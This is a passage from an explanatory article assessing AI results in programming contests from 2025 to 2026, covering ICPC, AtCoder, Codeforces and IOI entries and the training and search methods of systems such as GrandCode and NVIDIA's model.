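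The AI systems also struggled with different problems than the students did. Gemini missed problems B and G, but eight teams solved B and two solved G. Lin and Cheng note that the best human and AI solutions together would have covered all twelve problems. El-Kishky likewise said that some problems were hard for people but not for the AI, and vice versa.

### Did OpenAI beat the best?

A commenter on jonathanirvings's post wrote that the ICPC finals seemed to be the first major event where an AI had outperformed every human present. This seems correct, but the strongest individuals weren't there, because the eligibility rules exclude competitors like Korotkevich. Three good students sharing one keyboard may also work less efficiently than one exceptional person with their own computer. Romero estimated that at least a few dozen people on Codeforces were still better than the best AI models.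 Even an optimist under the same post offered only to bet $100 that an AI would beat Korotkevich in three out of ten top-division rounds within a year.

Google made a similar estimate of its own system. Lin and Cheng report that in internal tests on the 2023 and 2024 ICPC finals, a similar version of Gemini performed as well as the world's top 20 competitors. Google ran these tests after the contests, and nobody outside the company checked them. Still, Google had an incentive to present its system favorably, so if it claimed only a top-20 level, it probably didn't have good evidence for first place.

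The ICPC teams were strong, and OpenAI beat them by solving a problem that none of the 139 teams solved, not by a technicality such as faster typing. A team of the best professionals might also have solved all twelve problems, but nobody tried that in 2025.

Many competitors wanted to know how much computing the systems had used and how many programs they had written before choosing one to submit, but neither company disclosed this. Both systems made few submissions, though. OpenAI's made 20, and the St. Petersburg team made 21. However many programs OpenAI's two models wrote, the experimental model chose a correct one on the first try for 11 problems.

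One commenter worried that, because the ICPC doesn't limit submissions, an AI could use thousands of verdicts to work out the hidden tests. Others replied, correctly, that the ICPC's judge doesn't reveal which test a program failed, and that nobody could extract the tests with so few submissions.

Two models produced the perfect score together, so it doesn't show that the public version of GPT-5 could have done the same alone. The experimental model chose which of GPT-5's programs to submit. Without those choices, GPT-5 might have submitted several wrong programs first or missed a problem altogether. If it had competed alone and submitted the same 11 programs, it would have tied with St. Petersburg on problems solved, and the times would have decided first place. The ICPC is a team contest, so a pair of models fits its rules better than those of an individual championship.

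Some people doubted that the experimental model existed. One thought it ridiculous that the system had solved Problem C before much easier problems. Another person replied that OpenAI had probably run a copy on every problem in parallel, in which case the order means little, and someone else linked to the published solutions. Anyone could check these programs, but outsiders couldn't test the model that chose them. Crouse reports that OpenAI had no plans to release the model.

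Sponsorship was an issue at all three contests. OpenAI and Huawei were the two "Diamond Sponsors" of the ICPC, according to a comment in the Hacker News discussion *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results*. In OpenAI's welcome note, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the students that AI would eventually solve even the hardest contest problems. Pachocki had himself come second at the World Finals, but the commenter still found it inappropriate to say this to students in the week of their final.

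Organisers have a reason to describe a sponsor's entry generously, which may explain the warm tone of the ICPC's announcements. Faking the result would have been much harder, because the judging system tests programs automatically and OpenAI published its solutions. OpenAI also lost to Dębiak at an event it sponsored. The sponsorship is a better reason to question what the organisers left out, such as the computing power used and the exact terms of supervision, than to doubt that the programs worked.

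## How the forecast stood at the end of 2025

An AI won an open programming contest before Altman's deadline, but OpenAI had not built it. On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, took first place in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI said the four-hour run cost about $1,300.

### ALE-Agent's win

Entrants had to write a program that plans 500 turns of running an apple factory. There are ten kinds of machine, each with four levels. Machines at the lowest level make apples, and those at each higher level make machines of the level below. The program can upgrade one machine per turn, at a cost that varies greatly between machines. The goal is to finish with as many apples as possible.

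High-level machines produce far more over time. Over 500 turns, a basic machine that makes one apple a turn produces 500 apples. A second-level machine that builds one basic machine a turn leads to about 125,000 apples, and a third-level machine that builds one second-level machine a turn leads to about 21 million. Choosing which kind to concentrate on is hard because the most productive machines are expensive, and saving up for one delays everything else.

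Programs can search for a plan in several standard ways. A greedy program makes whichever purchase looks best at each turn and never revises earlier ones. Simulated annealing starts with a complete plan and repeatedly makes random changes, such as swapping two purchases. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre plan. Beam search builds many plans side by side and keeps only the most promising after each turn, 5,000 in this case. *AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025), written by the problem's author, gives the score and place that six methods would have earned.

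| Method | Score | Place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple greedy | 454,913,997 | 680th |
| Simulated annealing | 828,003,211 | 46th |
| Stronger greedy | 831,401,060 | 31st |
| Stronger greedy, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12th |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10th |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5th |

Annealing is good at timing purchases but bad at changing the overall strategy. Suppose a plan concentrates on the fourth kind of machine when the eighth would be better. Switching one purchase to the eighth kind lowers the score, because a single such machine achieves little without the others that support it. The search would have to switch dozens of purchases at once, which small random changes almost never do.

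ALE-Agent's winning program began with a greedy plan and improved it by annealing, as many people's programs did. But it also used three kinds of large change, each of which rebuilt much of the plan greedily in one step. Its greedy method treated machines that were not yet running as already valuable, so it could invest in them early. Sakana AI found that the large changes contributed significantly to the final score.

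The agent arrived at this program by trial and error. It had several language models write programs in parallel, tested the programs, kept the best and summarised the results as lessons for the next round. In one lesson, it compared the machines to investments that earn compound interest. The agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 calls a minute. It submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took first place. A competitor called yosupo competed with it for the lead, but ALE-Agent regained first place after about two and a half hours and kept it until the end.

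The win surprised itigo, who had expected language models to struggle with the problem because a good greedy method depends on insight gained from experiments. According to itigo's comments in Sakana AI's account, that insight never appeared in the agent's logs, and people still did better on the greedy part. The agent made up for this with a huge number of attempts and a clever form of annealing that itigo had not anticipated.

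Yoichi Iwata, the AtCoder administrator who had thought in July that OpenAI's model lagged behind people in creative heuristics, was impressed that ALE-Agent had gone beyond the problem author's expected solution. He also noted that yosupo had used large changes too, so a person had found the same general idea during the contest. The problem author's best method would have come fifth, so at least three people also beat it.

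### How strong the field was

Finishing first among 804 people in the open contest was probably no harder than finishing first among the 12 finalists at AtCoder's world final. All 12 finalists had earned their places over a year of contests, whereas the open contest drew a very mixed field. More than 120 entrants would have finished behind the simple greedy program, which scored little more than half as much as the best methods. Aliyeva (2026), in the Azernews report *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, calls the 804 entrants professional programmers, but Sakana AI says only that these contests attract programmers "including experts".

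The top of the field was stronger than this suggests. The methods that would have come fifth and twelfth differed by only 0.4 per cent, so a mediocre program had no chance of winning. Most of the entrants were probably not running similar agents. AtCoder had banned some uses of generative AI in the previous contest in the series, and ALE-Agent took part by special permission.

ALE-Agent's record over several contests is more informative than one win. Sakana AI developed the agent alongside *ALE-Bench* (2025), a collection of past AtCoder heuristic problems on which an agent can run tests, view pictures of its answers and revise its program. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people on 18 May 2025. After the agent's first win, in December, the company calculated a rating of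 2592 for it, which corresponds to 66th place among active users. Somebody ranked 66th can occasionally win a contest, particularly if the problem suits them.

The length of the contest may also have helped the agent. Iwata noted that its earlier high places had come especially in short contests, where programming speed matters more. The world final lasts ten hours, and Sakana AI listed longer tasks as one of the areas it still had to improve.

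### Five readings of the forecast

The table shows how Altman's forecast stood on 31 December 2025 under five readings.

| What "number one" could mean | Met? | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Codeforces rating | No | No published AI rating came close to the leaders |
| First in a world final for individuals | No | OpenAI came second in AtCoder's heuristic final |
| First in a world final for teams | Yes, outside the official ranking | OpenAI solved 12 of 12 problems at the ICPC |
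| First in any open contest | Yes, but by Sakana AI | ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 |
| General recognition | No | Organisers and competitors did not treat any AI as the best |

The Codeforces reading fits Altman's argument best, because the rankings he gave in Tokyo match that site's list. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on Codeforces*, a collection of published AI ratings, lists 2708 for Gemini 3 Pro as its highest rating in December 2025. That is slightly below the 2727 OpenAI had announced for o3 a year earlier. Models had improved in between, so the comparison mostly shows how much these estimates depend on the tester. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a rating for the experimental model it used at the ICPC, and that model might have scored far higher.

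A much better rating appeared six weeks after the deadline. The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, released on 12 February, had an estimated rating of 3455 without running any code. Even if Google had published this rating in December, it would have been 337 points below that of Benq, the leader in the snapshot described earlier. By the Elo formula, a model with that rating would finish ahead of Benq in about one round in eight.

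The world finals for individuals came closer to confirming Altman's forecast. Only Dębiak finished ahead of OpenAI in AtCoder's heuristic final, and only five school pupils finished ahead of it at the IOI. However, no AI entered AtCoder's algorithm final.

The perfect ICPC score is the best argument that Altman was right, but the ICPC is a team contest, and "the number one competitive programmer" normally means an individual. Anyone who accepts a team result as evidence would also have to call the three students from St. Petersburg the best programmers in the world, which hardly anyone in the field would do.

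ALE-Agent's win supports the weaker claim that some AI had come first in a contest. GPT-5.2 handled more than half of the agent's calls, so OpenAI could claim some credit, but Sakana AI designed the search and Google's model did much of the work. On the most natural reading, Altman's forecast had failed by the end of 2025, though it came closer than many people would have guessed when he made it.

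### How the forecasting questions ended

Forecasters settled the most prominent question for 2025 months before any AI earned a gold-level score live. On 18 April 2025, Manifold resolved "yes" on its question about whether an AI would win an IOI gold medal before 2026. Manifold took the answer from an older Metaculus question, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), which dates the achievement to 3 February 2025. Altman coincidentally spoke in Tokyo that same day.

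The reason was o3's retrospective run on the 2024 IOI. A Manifold trader linked to OpenAI's paper and was disappointed that nobody on the site had noticed it for a month. Prices support the complaint, since the version of the question with a deadline one year later stood at only 86 per cent on 12 April, two months after OpenAI published the o3 result. Any trader who had read the paper and the rules could have bought "yes" at a good price.

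Traders had already argued about whether a retrospective run should count. Under the question for 2024, one asked whether an AI had to compete in the actual Olympiad and said the criteria were unclear. Another quoted the Metaculus terms, under which an AI had to do well enough "on an IOI test" and the test only had to be the latest one. A third said equivalent conditions had to be enough, since an AI wasn't human and couldn't be a contestant. On that view, a company could still run the September problems in December and have the result count.

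Manifold resolved that earlier question as no on 1 January 2025, twelve days after OpenAI announced o3. One trader had bought "yes" hoping the public would get access to o3 in time for someone to test it. The traders agreed that what mattered was when the model was tested, not when it was released. If OpenAI had run o3 on the Olympiad problems in December and published the score immediately, the question might well have resolved as yes.

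Accepting o3 seems right under the written terms, since o3 beat the gold cut-off within the submission limit on the latest problems. But OpenAI ran the test itself, so outsiders had to trust that o3 kept to the time limit and did not use the internet.

Another Manifold question, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, had looser terms. It required an AI to "win Gold in that particular Olympiad Competition", which sounds like a live contest. But its creator had settled the IOI part as yes by 22 July, before the 2025 Olympiad began, and a comment below the question quoted the o3 paper. Once OpenAI's system placed sixth in the live contest, the disagreement no longer affected the answer for 2025, but it still affects the date and therefore how good the forecasts were. The Metaculus forecasters had expected a gold medal on 28 November 2025, almost ten months after the o3 paper but less than four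 months after the live result.

It is unclear how Manifold formally settled its two Codeforces questions. The first should almost certainly have resolved to "No", because no lab is known to have announced the required rating above 3985, so traders were right to have lost confidence by July.

The question about the best AI rating at the end of 2025 is harder to settle. If only published numbers count, o3's 2727 might still have been the highest, which would make the lowest range correct. Traders had given that range 1 per cent in April. Manifold also allowed unreleased models, so someone could have cited Altman's remark about a model near 50th place to argue for the range from 3000 to 3250, which traders had given 3 per cent. The range of 4000 or more, which they had given 72 per cent, was wrong in either case.

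### What people said about it

Altman doesn't appear to have claimed at the end of 2025 that his forecast had come true. He had good reason to say so if he believed it, and OpenAI had publicised each of its contest results.

Leading competitors thought that AI would soon pass them but had not done so yet. In July, *Humans are still better at competitive coding than AI* (Devlin, 2025) reported Dębiak's prediction that he might be the last human to win the AtCoder title. "That's probable," he told Devlin, adding that he would prefer not to be.

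Commentators disagreed more after the ICPC. The Algorithmic Bridge called OpenAI's perfect score "a clean victory for AI over us". *LiveCodeBench Pro*, published in the proceedings of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, opens by questioning reports that language models outperform elite humans, but its evidence came from models from the first half of the year and was dated by December. In January 2026, Azernews ran a headline saying that AI had defeated "all programmers". Sakana AI had more to gain from such a claim, but wrote that AI "does not always rival or surpass top humans".

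Contest organisers had begun to change their minds about what AI could do. An AI solved the third problem of one of AtCoder's Grand Contests, which were supposed to be too hard for AI. In *About the AI Usage in AGC073*, the contest's administrator, maroonrk, apologised to the participants. He had tested the problem on GPT-5 Pro until he ran out of queries, and the model had failed every time. He admitted that he had been overconfident and planned to ban AI from future Grand Contests. Solving one problem is far from winning a contest, but setters could no longer reliably tell which problems AI would fail to solve.

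The clearest statement about OpenAI's own level around the end of 2025 came during the AtCoder algorithm final in July 2026. Minaiev, a member of the OpenAI team, said that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of the problems in that contest, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

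## First places on Codeforces in early 2026

In February 2026, Google announced an estimated Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model uses much more computation for each question. That was far above earlier AI ratings on the site. Seven weeks later, a team called DeepReinforce reported that its system, GrandCode, had taken first place in three live Codeforces rounds.

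### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, calls the rating "staggering" but doesn't explain how it was measured. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the method. Google used the 222 problems with a difficulty rating above 1500 from all Codeforces contests from April to October 2025. The model had one attempt at each, without running code.

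These conditions were much stricter than those of OpenAI's o3 test, which let the model make many attempts and run code. But a single attempt by Deep Think may involve a lot of hidden work, since the earlier version that Google entered in the ICPC was a group of agents.

The note doesn't explain how Google turned the results into a rating, or whether it accounted for speed. Leaving out the easy problems may not matter much for a model this strong, though people in a real round have to spend time on them. All the contests ended months before the release, and the note doesn't mention searching the training data for their problems.

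*GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the Deep Think result as eighth place. This ranking presumably comes from comparing Deep Think's rating of 3455 with people's ratings, since it did not come eighth in any contest. The ranking depends on the date of the comparison. On the Codeforces rating list of 23 April 2026, ksun48 was eighth with 3461 and dXqwq ninth with 3436, so Deep Think would have been ninth.

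### The parts of GrandCode

DeepReinforce built GrandCode around Qwen 3.5-397B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A small classifier first sorts each problem into one of five difficulty levels. For an easy problem, the system writes many programs in parallel and tests them, while harder problems go through a longer process.

That treatment starts with a smaller model proposing a hypothesis, a claim about the problem that would make it easier to solve. The system tests the claim on small random inputs, comparing the results with those of a slow program that tries every possibility. For the counting problem described earlier, the claim might be that the answer comes from looking up past running totals. Without the opening 0, this method would give 3 for the row 1, 2, 3, −3, 3, while the slow program gives 5. The system would show the model this counterexample and ask for a better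 claim.

The hypothesis model can also use the mathematics engine Wolfram Alpha and search the web, with a filter to block published solutions. For some problems, the system computes the first few answers and looks them up in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which may already list a formula. Training raised the share of correct first hypotheses from 34 to 52 per cent on 200 test problems.

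Because a correct claim can still be useless, DeepReinforce also rewarded the hypothesis model in the later stages of training according to how much better programs were with its claim than without it.

The main solver receives the problem and any surviving hypotheses, then reasons and writes programs. In training, it got no reward for a program that crashed or gave a wrong answer. The reward for a correct program was higher the faster it ran compared with the slow program, which suits contests where a correct program can fail by exceeding the time limit.

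GrandCode then tests its candidate programs. It generates awkward inputs, runs all the candidates on them and keeps the inputs for which their outputs differ, since at least one program must be wrong there. Another model, trained on examples of real bugs, tries to write an input that breaks each candidate. GrandCode submits a program only if it passes all these tests.

DeepReinforce checked this on 50 real problems by submitting programs to Codeforces. The system chose a correct program for 42 problems with the basic tests and for 48 with the awkward inputs. It got the last two right only after using the judge's verdicts on failed submissions to write more tests.

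The slow program used to check other programs can't finish large inputs. To check faster programs on those inputs, GrandCode can reuse programs that the judge rejected with Time Limit Exceeded, since these may be correct but too slow to pass.

On hard problems, the solver's reasoning can exceed 100,000 tokens. A summarising model reads it in chunks and updates a short summary after each one, so the solver can continue from the summary instead of the full text. This saves computing, but in a test on 100 problems, the solver solved one fewer with summaries than without them.

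| Stage of development | Solved, of 100 | Hardest level solved, of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen model | 64 | 4 |
| After more training on contest problems | 71 | 6 |
| After training on reference solutions | 73 | 7 |
| With summaries | 72 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning of the whole system | 81 | 13 |
| With further training on the problem at hand | 85 | 15 |

On the same problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73 and GPT-5.4 solved 72, each including seven or eight at the hardest level. Before reinforcement learning, GrandCode was no better than these general models, some of which had generated its training material. Most of its lead over them comes from the last two stages.

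In the final stage, which takes place during the contest, GrandCode trains the solver on each problem that ordinary attempts fail to solve, using the scores of the solver's attempts as rewards. It trains a small, separate set of added parameters for each of these problems, which is quicker than retraining the whole model.

This training has a different aim from the training before the contest. Suppose one approach always produces a mediocre program, while another fails nine times in ten but is otherwise perfect. Training for the best average score might favour the first, but a contestant needs only one correct program. GrandCode therefore ranks its attempts and gives the attempt in place j the weight

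w_j = e^(−λj) / (sum of e^(−λm) over all places m)

When λ is 0, all attempts count equally. When λ is 1 and there are four attempts, the best gets 64 per cent of the weight and the others get 24, 9 and 3 per cent. DeepReinforce raises λ gradually, so training first improves the attempts in general and then concentrates on the best.

### Agentic GRPO

DeepReinforce trained GrandCode with a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was also used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem. This corrects for difficulty, because half marks are a good result on a problem where the other attempts earn nothing.

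The method works well when an attempt consists of one answer and one reward. In GrandCode, an attempt may include a first program, a round of tests, a corrected program and more tests. Ordinary GRPO gives every step the same final reward, so if a bad correction follows a good first program, training discourages both.

The final reward also comes late. Testing one program can take more than a minute, and a single attempt may include several tests. Meanwhile, other attempts finish and training changes the model. The reward then applies to steps that an older version of the model took and the current version might no longer take.

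Agentic GRPO uses each intermediate reward as soon as it is available, then corrects the step once the final reward is known. If r_i is the reward that attempt i earned at some stage and R_i is its final reward, the two signals for that stage are

immediate: A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

correction: C_i = (d_i − mean of d) / (standard deviation of d), where d_i = R_i − r_i

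The means and standard deviations are calculated across the group. In the following example, each of four attempts earns 1 or 0 for its first program and 1 or 0 for its final one. The last two columns compare the total signal for the first program under the two methods.

| First reward | Final reward | Immediate | Correction | Agentic GRPO | Ordinary GRPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
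| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1.41 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1.41 | +0.41 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the third attempt, the first program failed but led to a correct one. Training immediately discourages the failed program, then later encourages it by a larger amount. The net encouragement is still smaller than under ordinary GRPO because of the early failure.

If the two signals weren't divided by their standard deviations, they would add up to the final reward minus the group's average, as in ordinary GRPO before scaling. Li and colleagues scale them separately so that the signal with the larger spread doesn't dominate. In practice the sum is only a guide, because the two updates apply to different versions of the model and the system discards corrections that arrive too late.

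The idea is sensible, but it is unclear how much it helped, because the team published no comparison with ordinary GRPO. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised GrandCode's score from 72 to 81 problems.

### Three rounds in March

GrandCode entered three rounds within nine days. All times are in hours, minutes and seconds.

| Round | Date | Level | Length | Finished | Score, one account | Score, each program when ready |
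|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1087 | 21 March | Division 2 | 2:00:00 | 0:51:11 | 8,334 | 9,269 |
| 1088 | 28 March | Divisions 1 and 2 | 2:30:00 | 1:40:35 | 15,008 | 16,511 |
| 1089 | 29 March | Division 2 | 2:15:00 | 0:56:43 | 9,506 | 11,596 |

According to Li and colleagues, it came first in all three and was the first to finish every problem. There are two scores because DeepReinforce delayed submitting programs. Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI and watches the top of the standings most closely, so the team waited until the human contestants had nearly finished before submitting the full set from one account. Later submissions earn fewer points, and in Round 1088 the delay lowered the score by about 1,500 points.

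The higher scores are what GrandCode would have earned by submitting each program as soon as it was ready. The team says it made these submissions independently, which seems to mean from other accounts. Using several accounts in one contest is against the site's rules, as a contestant in Round 1088 admitted after getting a plagiarism warning for it.

The names of the three main accounts, averyjones1, yokeko and Vortex1, did not suggest an AI. Codeforces' ban on AI prohibited such an entry, and MikeMirzayanov had applied it even to unrated rounds. Li and colleagues mention no special permission like the one AtCoder gave Sakana AI. GrandCode's entry apparently broke the rules and was concealed.

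The organisers' lists of winners leave GrandCode out. In *Codeforces Round 1087 (Div. 2) Announcement*, OtterZ (2026) named DrAsm as the winner the morning after the round and promised an update once the site had rolled back some results. The Round 1088 list by Proof_by_QED (2026), who co-authored the round, starts with turmax, Korotkevich and ksun48. Most likely, Codeforces had disqualified GrandCode's accounts or the organisers recognised them as AI. The public evidence for GrandCode's first places is therefore a set of screenshots in DeepReinforce's own paper.

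Neither Codeforces' administrators nor its leading contestants appear to have commented publicly on GrandCode, but they said a lot about AI in general. Under the announcement of Round 1088, one contestant complained that AI had ruined the round. Another asked whether AI had really solved the 3,000-point problem F and called that "unbelievable". According to DeepReinforce, GrandCode solved F quickly enough to earn 2,895 of those points. A third contestant was pleased that the site had banned a different account about 30 seconds after that account solved the last problem.

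People outside research teams also used AI secretly. Yao found that people who rely on AI without the underlying skill tend to lose rating in contests, because of the time limits and the penalties for wrong submissions. The Codeforces user DNR, however, described a hard round in which AI had solved at least seven problems. DNR said that anyone who had quickly given the problems to GPT would have placed fourth or better, and that AI users had finished ahead of Korotkevich in two top-division rounds in a row. DNR thought ratings no longer had much value.

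### How strong the evidence is

Round 1088 is much better evidence than the two Division 2 rounds. Some contestants from the top tiers entered Division 2 rounds unofficially, as they are allowed to, but none of the ten leaders OtterZ listed for Round 1087 was among the site's ten highest-rated people a month later.

Four of those ten did finish in the top 15 of Round 1088: turmax (rated 3559 in April), Korotkevich (3541), ksun48 (3461) and Kevin114514 (3603), who came only fourteenth. Benq, jiangly and VivaciousAubergine, who were also rated above Korotkevich, are not on the list and may not have competed. If GrandCode had been only as good as the four in the top 15, it would still have finished ahead of all of them one time in five, so a single win over this field, though impressive, doesn't settle who is better.

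The scores also leave out some penalties for failed submissions. Li and colleagues think the effect is small, since no problem took more than four attempts. Codeforces normally deducts 50 points for each failed attempt, so the missing penalties in Round 1088 could total at most 1,350 points, for three failures on each of the nine scored tasks. That is almost as many points as were lost by waiting, but the true figure is probably far lower.

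GrandCode's speed is harder to dispute. Its programs for Round 1088 earned 88 per cent of the 18,750 points available, if each is scored as of the time it was ready. They earned over 96 per cent of the points for problem F but only 82 per cent for the supposedly easier problem E, which several human contestants also found harder. GrandCode can work on every problem at once, which raises its score because Codeforces awards more points for earlier solutions.

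The rounds are weaker evidence of how GrandCode handles the hardest problems, because each has only a few. GrandCode solved the last problem of Round 1088 but earned only 2,797 of its 4,000 points. In its own test, it failed 5 of the 20 problems at the hardest level, even with the extra training. At that rate, it would solve three such problems in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. A longer final made up mostly of such problems would be a much harder test than a Division 2 round that it finished in under an hour.

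The wins also did not put GrandCode at the top of the Codeforces rating list, because a rating builds up over many rounds and GrandCode used a new name for each one.

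## The AtCoder finals and the IOI of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's systems beat every human finalist in both the heuristic and algorithm divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. In August, a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA outscored the best contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). In 2025, AI had come second in AtCoder's heuristic final and sixth at the IOI, and had not entered the algorithm final.

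### Two days on one problem

Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), heuristic finalists worked on one problem over two days, compared with ten hours in 2025. They again had to wait five minutes between submissions, and could submit nothing between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. AtCoder again used a separate system test to decide the ranking.

The extra time should have helped people, because Sakana AI's agent had done best in short contests. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers had also chosen a problem designed to help humans succeed. They presumably looked for one that depends less on fast search and more on new ideas, where OpenAI's 2025 model was weak.

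The people still lost by a lot. Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho), the 2025 champion, wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". The gap is hard to express in points, because a slightly better plan might score 1 per cent more or twice as much, depending on the heuristic scoring formula the setters chose. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would need at least a few more days of work to match OpenAI's score, but stressed that this was a guess.

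If he is right, the finalists only needed more time, and the best of them would have matched in perhaps a week what OpenAI's system did in two days. The system may have had slightly more working time than they did, since the overnight rule only closed submissions and the system could keep running while they slept. But ten extra hours would explain little of a gap of several days.

### Five problems in seven hours

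The algorithm final was held the next day, and its 12 human contestants had seven hours to solve five problems. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI had stayed out of this division in 2025 because its models weren't good enough.

The Decoder reports that Dębiak, who followed the contest on X, said AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems take a lot of thought but are fairly easy to code. Fast typing therefore helps little. He rated two of the five problems, D and E, as unusually hard even for AtCoder.

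The table combines the point values from AtCoder with what The Decoder reports about who solved what.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved early | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved early | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved early | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved later still | Not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

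OpenAI's total is the sum of all five problem values. The best human, who competes as tour1st, finished with 4,300 points, a total that can only come from solving A, B and one of the two 2,500-point problems. No human solved E, so tour1st must have solved D.

OpenAI's system solved A, B and C within roughly an hour, for 3,300 points. Two hours into the contest, it had made several failed attempts at D and E, and no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours, bringing its score to 5,800. D decided the match, because with only A, B and C, OpenAI would have finished 1,000 points behind tour1st.

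As at the 2025 ICPC finals, different problems were hard for people and for AI. None of the 12 finalists solved C in seven hours, but the AI solved it quickly. At least one person solved D, which the AI was stuck on for hours. Tactics may explain some of this, since a finalist choosing between them could earn 1,000 more points from D.

Borys Minaiev, an ICPC world champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, commented on the livestream while the system was still working on E. He had expected it to solve everything, but said D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In the team's tests on earlier contests, the system had usually finished the whole set in under an hour, which suggested a much easier win.

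Dębiak also took the long wait as a sign that AI had moved past the stage where it either finds a solution quickly or is helpless. OpenAI's o3 had been much closer to that stage, since it never wrote a correct program for most of the problems it failed. The new system failed at D repeatedly before solving it. It is unclear whether it built on its failures or just made enough fresh attempts for one to succeed.

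Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness that increases the computing used on each problem. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was due to release that week, and it had no internet access. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much computing the system used, so outsiders can't tell how well a single copy of GPT-5.6 would have done. They can at least test GPT-5.6, whereas they couldn't test the experimental model behind OpenAI's perfect ICPC score.

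The two AtCoder wins are better evidence than any of the results from 2025. The finalists had qualified against adults as well as students, they competed in person, and the two divisions test different skills. An AI that was only as good as the finalists would rarely win both, let alone by such margins. However, the same system may not have won both, since Minaiev was describing the algorithm entry and OpenAI may have used a different model in the heuristic final.

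### "Humanity surrenders"

AtCoder had offered a Humanity Prevails Award in each division to anyone who finished first and also beat the AI. Each award was worth 600,000 yen, on top of the million-yen first prize. Nobody earned either one. Understanding AI reports that the organisers instead gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards at the closing ceremony for its results in the two contests.

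These awards are partly a joke and are not titles. AtCoder's prize rules separate finishing first from defeating the AI, which implies that OpenAI's system stayed outside the official ranking and that a person still took first prize in each division. Still, at the end of 2025 no organiser had treated an AI as the best in the field. Seven months later AtCoder, which runs one of the strongest finals and holds all the programs and submission times, publicly conceded both of its divisions to an AI.

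OpenAI sponsored the algorithm contest, so AtCoder had a reason to be gracious toward it, but an automatic judge awarded the points, which left AtCoder much less room to influence the result. Dębiak's verdict is also useful evidence, even though he once worked at OpenAI, because a defeated champion has no obvious reason to exaggerate his defeat.

Understanding AI wrote that this was probably the last time humans had a realistic chance against top AI models in a programming contest. The heuristic result supports that prediction better than the algorithm result does. In the algorithm final, OpenAI's lead depended on two problems that its system solved only after hours of failed attempts. The contest might have been close if the set had included more problems of that kind.

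### NVIDIA's model at the IOI

The IOI took place in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August. NVIDIA ran its system, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, on the six tasks during the contest, before they were public. It scored 535.4 points out of 600. Xu Qiwen, the human winner, scored 498.27, and the gold cut-off was 361.12.

Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, report that it had the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants, and no internet access. Like the contestants, it could run its own code. The researchers believe it is the first AI to outscore the best human on any set of IOI tasks.

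The underlying model has 550 billion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active at a time. NVIDIA prepared it for contests mainly by training it to imitate the output of another model, GLM-5.2. The company collected 22,000 problems from two decades of competitions and online sites, and had GLM-5.2 write out its reasoning and a program for such problems. In some of the training examples, GLM-5.2 improved an earlier solution, which is close to what NVIDIA's model would have to do in the contest.

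NVIDIA did not apply reinforcement learning to contest problems at this size because of limited computing resources. Its experiments with a much smaller model suggest that the extra training might have added little. In a single attempt at the 2025 IOI tasks, the smaller model scored 130 points before training, 280 after imitation and 291 after reinforcement learning.

This only weakly challenges OpenAI's conclusion that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards was the way to progress. Imitation needs a strong model to imitate, and such models have normally been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's large model also started from a version that had already been through some reinforcement learning.

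Before the contest, NVIDIA gave up some of its model's accuracy to make it faster. It stored the model's numbers with less precision and had it predict several tokens at once, which made it 3.7 times as fast. On the 2025 tasks, the average score of a single attempt fell from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent, or from about 356 points to 317. GLM-5.2, the model it had learned from, scored 66 per cent on the same test, about 396 points. NVIDIA still beat the best human with a model that was clearly weaker per attempt than GLM-5.2, so the way it used the attempts must have mattered a great deal.

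### How GenCorrect works

NVIDIA's procedure, GenCorrect, divides the 50 submissions for each task into five rounds of ten. The scores from each round guide the next, much as a contestant uses the judge's response to decide what to fix.

In each of the first four rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs in parallel, and the system compiles them. The prompt contains the whole task and an instruction to choose one subtask and try to solve only that one. With o1-ioi, OpenAI's engineers had split the tasks into subtasks themselves.

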